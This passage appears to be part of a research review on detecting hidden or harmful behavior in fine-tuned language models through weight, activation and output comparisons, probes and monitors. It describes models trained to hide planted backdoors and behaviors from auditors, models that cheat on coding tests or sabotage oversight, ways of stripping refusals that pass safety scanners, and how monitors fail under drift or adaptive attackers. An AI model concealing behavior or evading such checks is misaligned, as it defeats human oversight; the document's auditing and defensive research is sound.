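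These results weaken the case for reading activations when both models' output probabilities are available. But comparing outputs on ordinary text can miss a hidden behavior, just as averaging activations can, because the behavior may not show up on such text. The obvious example is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested methods that compare weights, activations or outputs on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The weight methods find the directions that the changed weights write most strongly into the residual stream and translate them into tokens. On ordinary backdoors, comparing outputs worked as well as any other method. When the researchers trained the models to behave like the original without the trigger, words for the hidden behavior fell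 far down the lists produced from activations and outputs. The best weight method still ranked such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Other variations hid the backdoor from weight comparisons but not from activation or output comparisons, so no single method worked on every variation.

These rankings are not detection rates, because the researchers chose the target words in advance, which an auditor couldn't do. The paper's control models also show how easily a comparison can mislead. Each control was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but learned to answer them normally. A method that searches the weights for the trigger ranked it just as high in the controls, because they had also learned to recognize the phrase. A high ranking therefore showed that training had changed the model, but not that it had added a backdoor.

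Comparing a base model with its chat version has a similar problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that the two versions of one model diverge internally on politically sensitive topics, but notes that such a comparison can't distinguish a planted behavior from any other effect of later training.

### Giving the tools to an auditor

An outside auditor may not have the earlier model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested what auditors can find without it. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They taught each behavior through either example conversations or synthetic documents that described it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behavior, either by having them imitate answers that concealed it or by using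 KTO, a method that also penalizes answers that reveal it. These combinations produced 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. With plain chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used only outputs, raised this to 58.0%. This tool had another language model write many openings for the target model to continue as raw text, without the chat template.

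The five tools that used the target model's internals were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The average effect of these tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned to conceal it | Change in success with internal tools |
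|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Imitation | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Example conversations | Imitation | +0.9 points (33.5% to 34.4%) |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The output-only tool had a similar weakness. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, perhaps because continuing raw text is close to how those models learned the behavior. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

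Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they traced it to three problems:

- **The agent often ignored a tool.** When it could have the model continue raw text but had to write the openings itself, it never did so in two thirds of runs.
- **Misleading evidence crowded out better ideas.** Steering toward honesty made models admit to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.
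- **The agent struggled to turn a clue into a hypothesis.** One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. SAEs found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about coding.

In other cases the tools worked as intended. The agent found one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. Two output-only tools did slightly better, with 15. A stronger agent might close part of the gap, but it can't make up for a tool that returns no useful evidence.

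### Are planted behaviors realistic?

Ordinary models have habits that nobody planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for such habits and tested their causes by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that returns random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

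The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. SAEs, activation oracles and a tool that describes activations in words did not improve its predictions. The tools also didn't help models from other companies, and they didn't help after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings, so the lack of improvement is unlikely to be due to a weak agent.

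Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviors are easier to find because they look out of place in the model's activations. If a model has learned to hide the word "leaf", the concept is active even when the prompt never mentions leaves. By contrast, the cause of the misread function is easy to see, but the link between that cause and the error is missing. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both, but one analysis found an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behavior.

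This is a reason to be cautious about relying on results from model organisms, but it doesn't directly test model diffing. The tools were used on one model instead of to compare two, and the task was to explain a known behavior rather than discover an unknown one.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested before-and-after comparisons on 61 small models trained to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the topic was military. Models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, so differences in how easy it was to find would mostly reflect how they had learned it. When given the differences in activations before and after training, an activation oracle revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% when the quirk had been worked into the model's normal preference training, which is closer to how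 an accidental habit might arise. For another 96 models, which had learned a quirk by imitating the outputs of a model that already had it, the rate was 16.3%.

These experiments also give only mixed support to the finding that mixing in ordinary data hides the trace. With equal amounts of quirk-related and unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. Controlling the strength of the behavior may explain part of the disagreement, since dilution can weaken the behavior as well as its trace. But the two studies also used different training data and different ways of reading the activations. Dilution alone doesn't reliably make a model organism realistic, and success on one kind of organism is weak evidence of success on another.

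### Equal scores, different weight changes

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can also matter, even when both give nearly the same test scores. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that an encoder model classified prompts as safe or unsafe with 84.45% accuracy after LoRA and 84.07% after full fine-tuning, averaged over 15 runs each.

The weights can still change in quite different ways. Singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix into separate directions, each with a strength. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning slightly adjusts the strongest existing directions, while LoRA often adds strong new ones, which they call intruder dimensions, that are nearly perpendicular to all the old ones.

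Intruder dimensions also affect behavior outside the fine-tuning task. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on math problems, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This undid a third of the damage fine-tuning had done to the model's predictions of general text, while accuracy on the math task fell by only 0.1%. Shrinking the original directions instead made the damage worse.

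Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when intruders appear. LoRA's update γBA creates a new direction in a weight matrix W roughly when

γσ₁(BA) > θ

where σ₁(BA) is the strength of the update's largest direction and θ is a threshold calculated from W alone. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of layers. At rank 256, intruders appeared in 91% of Mistral-7B's layers but in none of OLMo-2-7B's. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over so many directions that none comes near the threshold.

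All 56 AuditBench models learned their behaviors through LoRA. A method that looks for a few strong directions in the weights could therefore do well on these models but worse on fully fine-tuned ones. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight comparison worked on a backdoor trained with either LoRA or full fine-tuning.

The choice of fine-tuning method can even affect whether there is an unwanted behavior to find. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. With LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. On the prompts used in the main analysis, LoRA also moved the chat model's activations toward a direction associated with misalignment, while full fine-tuning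 moved them away from it. On a second set of prompts, both methods moved the activations away from that direction, and full fine-tuning moved them further. However, full fine-tuning does not prevent misalignment in general, since about 19% of the model's answers were misaligned when it was fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice instead of insecure code.

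## Which internal measurements predict dangerous behavior?

Predicting dangerous behavior is a narrower problem than auditing, which searches for behaviors nobody has identified yet. Researchers choose a harmful behavior, then test whether a number computed from a model's activations indicates how much of it the model will show. To be useful, the number should predict the measured rate of that behavior in models it wasn't tuned on, and do so better than a quick test of the model's outputs.

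A tester can check a model's outputs in a few minutes by sending it 20 harmful requests and counting how many it helps with. If the model would comply with half of all similar requests, the measured rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that nearly always refuses from one that nearly always complies. An internal measurement is useful only if it is faster or more accurate than this test, or if it detects behavior that the test prompts don't bring out.

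### A scanner for missing safety training

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) introduced a scanner that measures how far apart a model's activations are for harmful and harmless requests. It uses 16 pairs of similar requests, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. The scanner subtracts the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones to get a direction, then calculates the d′ between the two groups along that direction. The frozen-probe study also measured separation this way, but the scanner finds a new direction for each model. It tries a range of middle and later layers and keeps the one with the largest separation. A separation above 3.5 counts as a pass, and one below 2 suggests that the model has had no safety training.

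Messenger scanned 14 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and measured how many of 20 harmful requests each complied with. The set included ordinary instruction-tuned models, base models, and versions altered to stop refusing. Models with greater separation tended to comply with fewer requests (r = −0.546, p = 0.043), and separation accounted for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was −0.423, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

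Messenger also set the thresholds using 13 models at a time and classified the one left out. This gave the expected category for 10 of the 14 models, or 71%. In two of the four errors, the scanner's classification fitted the model's behavior better than the expected category did. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct is labeled an ordinary instruction-tuned model, but its separation was only 1.39 and it complied with 95% of the harmful requests.

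A low separation score was much more informative than a high one. All six models that scored below 3.5 complied with at least 75% of the requests, while the eight above 3.5 complied with anywhere from 5% to 100%. Among the six ordinary instruction-tuned models that passed, the correlation between separation and compliance is only about 0.04, based on Messenger's published figures. The scanner can often detect whether a model has safety training, but it doesn't rank safety-trained models by how often they comply.

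The scores also depend heavily on the choice of requests. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs, the typical 95% interval was 3.4 units wide, and 62% of the intervals included the pass threshold. One model scored 8.37, above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95, because the method picks the direction that best separates the pairs it is given.

### Four ways to lose refusals

Messenger found four kinds of safety modification, which change the activations in different ways. The table compares an example of each with the original model or, for Dolphin, with the nearest published equivalent.

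| Modification | Example | Separation | Cosine similarity to the original direction | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | Dolphin 2.9 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Removing the refusal direction from the weights | A version of Llama-3.1-8B | 3.33 | 0.55 | 93% |
| Rotating the refusal direction | A version of Gemma-2-9B | 4.54 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Further training that leaves the geometry intact | DarkIdol, a version of Llama-3.1-8B | 5.45 | Mostly preserved | 97% |

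The altered Gemma model passes the separation test, so Messenger recommends a second test that compares a model's direction with that of a trusted original. A model fails if the cosine similarity is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%. Messenger reports that this test catches the Gemma model, but at the layer the scanner would choose, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the limits. The model fails only at other layers, where the similarity fell as low as 0.70.

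Neither test catches DarkIdol. Its separation stayed above 4 at every layer Messenger checked, from 20% to 90% of the way through the model. Its developer hasn't published the training procedure, but Messenger suggests that it may have changed only the last layers or the choice of output tokens. DarkIdol would then be a full-sized example of the same change as in the toy network whose readout changed while its hidden layer stayed the same.

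Messenger did not compare the scanner's predictions with those of a short output test. The 20-request test took two to three minutes per model, while a scan took 10 to 40 seconds. Judging by the spread of the published compliance rates, rates on a second set of 20 similar requests would correlate with those on the first at roughly 0.9. The scanner is therefore faster but probably much worse at predicting this kind of compliance.

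### Detecting contaminated training data

Internal measurements are more likely to beat output tests when the harmful behavior is rare. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tries to detect whether someone mixed harmful medical advice into a model's fine-tuning data. The method needs the original model, the fine-tuned model and 10 to 30 unlabeled prompts. It subtracts one model's activations from the other's and passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. It then drops the latents associated with style and sums the squares of the rest, and a large total suggests contamination.

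In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, this score perfectly separated contaminated from clean fine-tuning (AUROC 1.000), even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. When Parekh fine-tuned the model on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens, the AUROC was only about 0.5, so the score wasn't just detecting any change in the model.

Generated text first showed harm at 7.5% contamination, when 4 of 30 answers were harmful. To make harm easier to find, Parekh had exaggerated the difference between the two models' logits while generating the answers. But with only 30 prompts, a model that gave harmful answers 1% of the time would give none about 74% of the time. In a separate experiment, Parekh reports that a model with 5% contamination had a harm rate of 70%, and that suppressing the relevant latents cut the rate to 10%. The 70% rate is hard to reconcile with the 7.5% threshold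 unless the prompts in that experiment were much more likely to elicit harm.

The KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities would be a fairer baseline than sampled text. On the related task of picking out individual harmful prompts, KL divergence and CANARY both had an AUROC of 0.96, so it is unclear whether CANARY would beat KL divergence at detecting contaminated models.

CANARY was also less reliable outside the main experiments. Its AUROC was about 0.82 for SmolLM2, another small model, at 5% contamination, and 0.82 to 0.86 when Parekh fine-tuned the Qwen model with a rank-4 LoRA. Parekh argues that such a small adapter also limits how much harm an attacker can implant, but the planted behaviors in AuditBench all came from LoRA training, which is a reason to doubt that low rank offers much protection. CANARY's score also predicts what was in the training data rather than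 how often the model will cause harm.

### Directions behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated topics. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. After they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

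Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on incorrect answers in nine areas, including health, law and code, and used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare its activations before and after. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activation had increased most and identified the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

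The strongest latent, called "toxic persona", normally activates on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed those answers. The increase in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned versions from those trained on correct answers. This result is partly circular because the researchers chose the latent using many of the same misaligned models. The versions trained on subtly incorrect advice are a better test because they weren't used to choose it.

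There is also some evidence that the latent gives an early warning. It became substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In another case, a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on the same misalignment test, but the latent was more active than before. However, other output tests also revealed the problem, showing that this model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

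A single internal measurement can't cover every kind of misbehavior. Wang and colleagues found that steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, though steering with a sarcasm latent did increase factual errors. They also acknowledge that they knew which behavior they were looking for and could elicit it easily.

### Removing a persona during training

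A direction that separates good answers from bad ones might reflect their topic or tone instead of misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) averages the difference between misaligned and aligned answers across 50 pairs, and notes that the result may also encode content or style.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reduced this problem by running Qwen2.5-14B on the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the activations on the answer had to come from the description. The main directions of difference overlapped strongly across four unrelated topics, and they existed before any fine-tuning on bad data.

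Nadaf then tested whether these directions cause emergent misalignment:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad data | 27.7% |
| The same fine-tuning, with the persona directions removed from the activations throughout | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, with the persona directions added to the activations | Up to 45.4% |

Removing the same number of random directions made no difference, so this is strong evidence that the persona directions matter in this model. But removing the persona directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so we can't tell whether they are specific to broad misalignment or the model needed them to learn from the bad examples at all.

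In another experiment, Nadaf's internal forecast succeeded on one measure and failed on another. Nadaf used the gradient at the first training step to predict how much training would raise the probability of misaligned answers to various prompts. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 to 0.80. They also suggested that insecure code would do more damage than the same code presented as teaching material. But when the trained models wrote their own answers, 1.8% to 5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

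### When bad data don't cause broad misbehavior

Most of these experiments started from models known to become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how common the effect is. They fine-tuned 12 open models from four families on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two random seeds. They counted a model as affected only if training on insecure code made it significantly more misaligned than training on secure code did.

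Only 2 of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, were affected with both seeds, and another three were affected with one. When a successful replication in GPT-4o is included, the size of the effect had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of parameters. An internal measurement should predict the effect better than parameter count does, since parameter count requires no measurement.

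The ten models without a consistent effect would make a good test for the persona directions. Wang and colleagues showed that the toxic persona latent separates models trained on bad answers from models trained on good ones. A developer also needs to know whether it separates models that became misaligned from models that were trained on the same bad data but did not. If a direction activates in both groups because of the training data, a check based on it will raise many false alarms.

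The answer may also depend on how researchers define misalignment, because the same internal measurement could look accurate under one definition and useless under another. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models, partly because their test questions about harm and safety overlapped with the training topic. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted answers as misaligned only if they showed clear malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. By that standard, training on incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-14B, while training on answers written by an "evil" character caused much more.

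### Predicting side effects by category

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, ran the test closest to what a developer would want. They collected 213 versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that other people had fine-tuned and published, mostly without intending to change the models' safety. They measured how much each version's answers to harmful requests had changed in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks.

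They then trained an introspection adapter, a small module that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its behavior has changed. Their version receives the original model's activations and the changes from fine-tuning as separate inputs. They compared it with a probe trained on the model's activations and with always guessing the most common answer from the training set. The table shows how often each method correctly identified whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither.

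| New in the test | Original model | Adapter | Probe | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-14B | 72.6% | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| Models | Gemma3-12B | 60.6% | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Categories | Qwen3-14B | 66.9% | 64.8% | 43.7% |
| Categories | Gemma3-12B | 61.2% | 64.7% | 45.0% |
| Models and categories | Qwen3-14B | 56.3% | 45.0% | 48.4% |
| Models and categories | Gemma3-12B | 51.9% | 47.1% | 51.0% |

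Both methods did well on new categories when they had been trained on the same models, but they did worse on new models. On new models, the adapter beat guessing by 7 or 8 points in familiar categories, but when the categories were new too, its lead on Gemma fell to less than a point. Accuracy slightly understates the adapter's advantage, because always giving the same answer can score well when that answer is common. When the researchers gave the three answers equal weight, the adapter scored twice as high as guessing on Qwen with new models and new categories, but only slightly higher on Gemma. Only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the test set, so a few unusual ones could have shifted any of these results.

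These modest scores are stronger evidence than the perfect scores from planted behavior, because the study used ordinary models and kept all models from the same publisher on the same side of the split. But it did not test whether a small sample of each model's answers would have predicted the changes better.

Asking a model about itself is an even easier test of outputs. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did this with 15 versions of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. Some were original models, some had been misaligned by fine-tuning, and some had then been given corrective training. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the measured harm in their answers. For their choices between harmless and harmful options in hypothetical situations, the correlation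 was 0.90.

These correlations are much stronger than the scanner's, although the models and tests were too different for a direct comparison. A model trained to conceal a behavior may also conceal it in its self-reports. Even without such training, the reports could be too favorable. After corrective training on trivia questions, the models' answers still had an average harmfulness of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their average self-rating had fallen to 0.14.

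### Does drift from the Assistant come before harm?

A model's internal state can also change during a conversation while its weights stay fixed. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, such as editor, ghost and jester, and recorded each model's average activations in each role. They then subtracted the average across all the roles from the model's average activations when it answered as its usual self. This difference gives a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it indicates how close the model is to its default character.

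In simulated conversations about coding or writing, the models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis. They moved away from it when users described emotional distress or pressed the models about their nature. Anthropic's summary of the research describes a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B gradually took on the role of a distressed user's romantic companion. The model had drifted away from the Assistant end by the time it responded enthusiastically to the user's hints at self-harm.

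Lu and colleagues tested more systematically whether drift comes before harmful replies. They gave a model a role and an unrelated question, measured its position on the axis as it answered, and then asked a harmful question. The position during the first answer had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies in the next turn. So drift comes before harmful replies to some extent, but it accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in their rate.

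Part of the reason is that the axis measures distance from the Assistant, and not all other characters are dangerous. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, but the demon gives harmful replies more often. Models near the Assistant end rarely gave harmful replies, so the axis is more useful for ruling out this kind of harm than for predicting it.

For predicting harm, the model's activations may add little to the text of the conversation, although Lu and colleagues didn't test this. The role prompt came before both the drift and the harmful reply, and anyone reading it could see whether the model had been told to play a demon or an angel. Lu and colleagues also found that the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position.

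The axis has a clearer use in changing behavior. If a model's position falls below a floor τ, activation capping moves it back up:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is an activation vector and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. With a floor of 5, a position of 3 becomes 5 and a position of 7 stays the same. On jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful character, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. This shows that the axis affects behavior in these conversations, but not that it predicts behavior precisely.

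### Targeted directions and whole-layer scores

Change along a direction tied to harmful behavior should predict harm better than total change in a layer, because most of what changes in a layer has nothing to do with harm. Suppose a model's refusals depend only on the first of two activations. Harmless training shifts the activations by (0, 10), and harmful training shifts them by (1, 3). The total shift is 10 for the harmless training and about 3.2 for the harmful training, so a whole-layer measure would rate the harmless training as more dangerous. The first activation alone shifts by 0 and 1, which ranks the two correctly.

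In trained models too, the size of an internal change can be a poor predictor of dangerous behavior. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that learning a harmless task moved a model's activations further than an attack that restored its harmful abilities. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) describes three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, before and after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Two of them had similar drift scores, 48.6 and 46.0, but refusals fell from 85% to 0% in the first and rose from 5% to 15% in the second. These refusal rates come from only 20 prompts, but the fall from 85% to 0% is far too large to be chance.

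General similarity can still track safety. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through a training run that raised an RSA score from 0.06 to 0.24. The success rate of attacks fell from 24.2% to as low as 15.1%, and the RSA score accounted for 85.5% of the variation in that rate between checkpoints. However, successive checkpoints of one model are not independent, and anything else that changed steadily during training would also have correlated with the success rate. The RSA score and the success rate did reverse direction together late in training, which makes coincidence less likely.

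Researchers can also make a whole-layer score more specific by choosing where and on what inputs to measure it. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) found that activations in safety-sensitive layers of Llama models moved much more after training on data that weakened safety than after training on other data. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) divides the drift on harmful prompts by the drift on harmless ones:

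ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio well above 1 means the change is concentrated on harmful prompts. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio reached 2.27 in the later layers. It also reached 2.21 in early layers, but those layers had hardly changed, so the ratio there was mostly noise from dividing one tiny number by another.

Parekh's test on individual prompts comes closest to a direct comparison of general and targeted measurements. The total size of the change in activations identified harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.88, which rose to 0.96 after filtering out style. A refusal direction fitted to labeled examples reached 1.00. This supports targeted measurements, though the task was to recognize harmful prompts, not to predict what a model would do with them. The strongest link to measured behavior also comes from a targeted measurement,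 the frozen harmfulness probe. Across 138 models, its loss of separation closely tracked the rise in harmful compliance.

The evidence that causal tests improve prediction is weaker. Steering showed that the Assistant Axis affects behavior, but the axis was only a moderate predictor. Cao and colleagues never tested the causal role of their probe. Steering can show that a direction can change a model's behavior, but not that differences along this direction explain why one model is more dangerous than another, because behavior can also change through other mechanisms, as it did in DarkIdol. A causal test is still worth doing because it can rule out directions that only reflect topic or style.

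Frozen classifiers can also fail when the embeddings they read drift slightly. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that such drift lowered the AUROC of safety classifiers from as much as 0.90 to about 0.5. The frozen probes held up far better under actual fine-tuning, but a developer can't assume that they will hold up as well after the next update.

### The measurements side by side

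The effect sizes in this table describe different outcomes, so they don't form a ranking.

| Measurement | What it predicted | Models | Effect size | Comparison with output tests | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class separation, from Messenger | Harmful compliance | 14 | Correlation −0.546; rank correlation −0.423, not significant | None | DarkIdol passed but complied with 97% of harmful requests |
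| CANARY score, from Parekh | Harmful examples in the training data | Versions of 4 small models, mainly one | AUROC 1.000 at 1% contamination | Ahead of sampled text; tied with KL divergence on single prompts | AUROC 0.82 to 0.86 with rank-4 LoRA |
| Toxic persona latent, from Wang and colleagues | Emergent misalignment | Versions of GPT-4o | Perfect separation | Rose at 5% bad data, while the main output score was 0% | Chosen partly on the same models |
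| Persona directions, from Nadaf | Tested as a cause, not a predictor | 1 | Removal cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0% | None | Removal also blocked the narrow behavior |
| Introspection adapter, from Yoshida and colleagues | Safer, riskier or unchanged, by category | 213 versions of 2 models | New models and categories: 56.3% against 48.4% for guessing (Qwen), 51.9% against 51.0% (Gemma) | None | Almost no better than guessing on Gemma |
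| Assistant Axis, from Lu and colleagues | Harmful replies in the next turn | 3 | Correlation 0.39 to 0.52 | None | Doesn't distinguish harmless characters from harmful ones |
| General similarity (RSA) | Success of attacks during training | Checkpoints of 1 model | 85.5% of variation | None | Small but important features barely affect the score |
| Total drift in activations | Loss of refusals | 3 guard models | No consistent relationship | None | Harmless training can cause more drift than harmful training |
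| Frozen probe at the template's last token, from Cao and colleagues | Rise in harmful compliance | 138 versions of 8 models | Rank correlation −0.87 | None | The same reading means different things in different models |

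## What does passing or failing an internal check show?

Suppose a company monitors its chatbot with a deception probe, and the probe's score jumps during an answer. The company could draw several conclusions, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Conclusion | Test that supports it |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about deception | A probe separates honest answers from deceptive ones |
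| The model uses that information | Ablating it changes the model's answers |
| The information causes deceptive behavior | Steering with it makes the model deceive, while steering with random directions doesn't |
| The link will last | The result holds on new kinds of input, and again in a new test after every update |

In the toy network, a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. The second hidden activation is 1 for input a and −1 for input b, so a probe on that activation always tells the two inputs apart. But the readout weights are [2, 0], so setting the activation to zero doesn't change the output.

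With the original weights of [1, 1], the same ablation changes both outputs to 1. Adding 2 to the second activation on input b raises the output from 0 to 2, so changing this activation can also change the output. But on a new input, (3, −1), the output is 2 even though the second activation is negative. The probe gets this input wrong even though it passed every earlier test.

A monitor can work even if the information it detects has no causal link to the harm, as long as the two keep occurring together. A causal link is one reason to expect that they will.

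Ablation is harder to interpret in a language model, because the same information may be available in many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize deceptive arguments. Accuracy was above 90% in the best cases but no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters. They then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and looked for another, finding about 20 in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. If removing a single direction changes nothing, the model may still be using the others. Steering and probing can also give different results. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a mismatch between detecting deception and controlling it.

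### Monitors for risky requests

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as those involving medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by telltale words such as "trivial". Their main probe used one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and averaged over all the tokens, using weights learned in training.

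On six other datasets, mostly of real conversations and medical text, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the best language model monitor caught 55%. The probe needed about a millionth of the computation of comparable language model monitors. It improved noticeably with as few as 32 added examples from the setting where it would be used. The researchers discarded cases with ambiguous stakes, so ordinary traffic would probably be harder.

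Google now runs probes of this kind in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes experiments that informed them, which tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging scores across tokens dilutes the signal. If one token scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1 over 100 tokens but only 0.001 over 10,000. The researchers got better results by using the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text instead.

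The best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of requests with the least certain probe results to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. Neither the probes nor the combined method did much to stop attackers who kept revising their prompts.

A probe can be at least as accurate as a text monitor. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a probe that the AI company Reflection AI trained on more than a million labeled pieces of long agent sessions. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. Running it on an additional processor reduced the system's output speed by 0.6%. In a replay of earlier attacks on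 the company's model, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when every flagged attack was counted as blocked. Live attackers might succeed more often, because they could change tactics in response to the probe.

### How many alarms are real?

False-alarm rates of 1% or 5% sound low, but their effect depends on how rare the danger is. If p is the share of responses that are dangerous, d the share of those that the monitor detects, and f the false-alarm rate, then

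share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate. The table shows the results for 100,000 responses if the monitor detects 90% of the dangerous ones, and if a model update lowers that to 60%.

| | 90% detection | 60% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous responses flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Dangerous responses missed | 10 | 40 |
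| Harmless responses flagged | 999 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Chance that an unflagged response is dangerous | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 2,500 |

If a company blocked every response that the better monitor flagged, about 92% of the blocked responses would still be harmless. Before the update, a response that passes is about ten times less likely to be dangerous than an unchecked one. After the update, 4 in 10 dangerous responses pass, so a response that passes is only about 2.5 times less likely to be dangerous.

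A drop of this size is realistic, since some frozen probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests after fine-tuning had weakened refusal. Nearly all the alarms were already false before the drop, so the total falls only from 1,089 to 1,059 and the drop would be easy to overlook. The company would have to test the monitor again on labeled examples to detect it.

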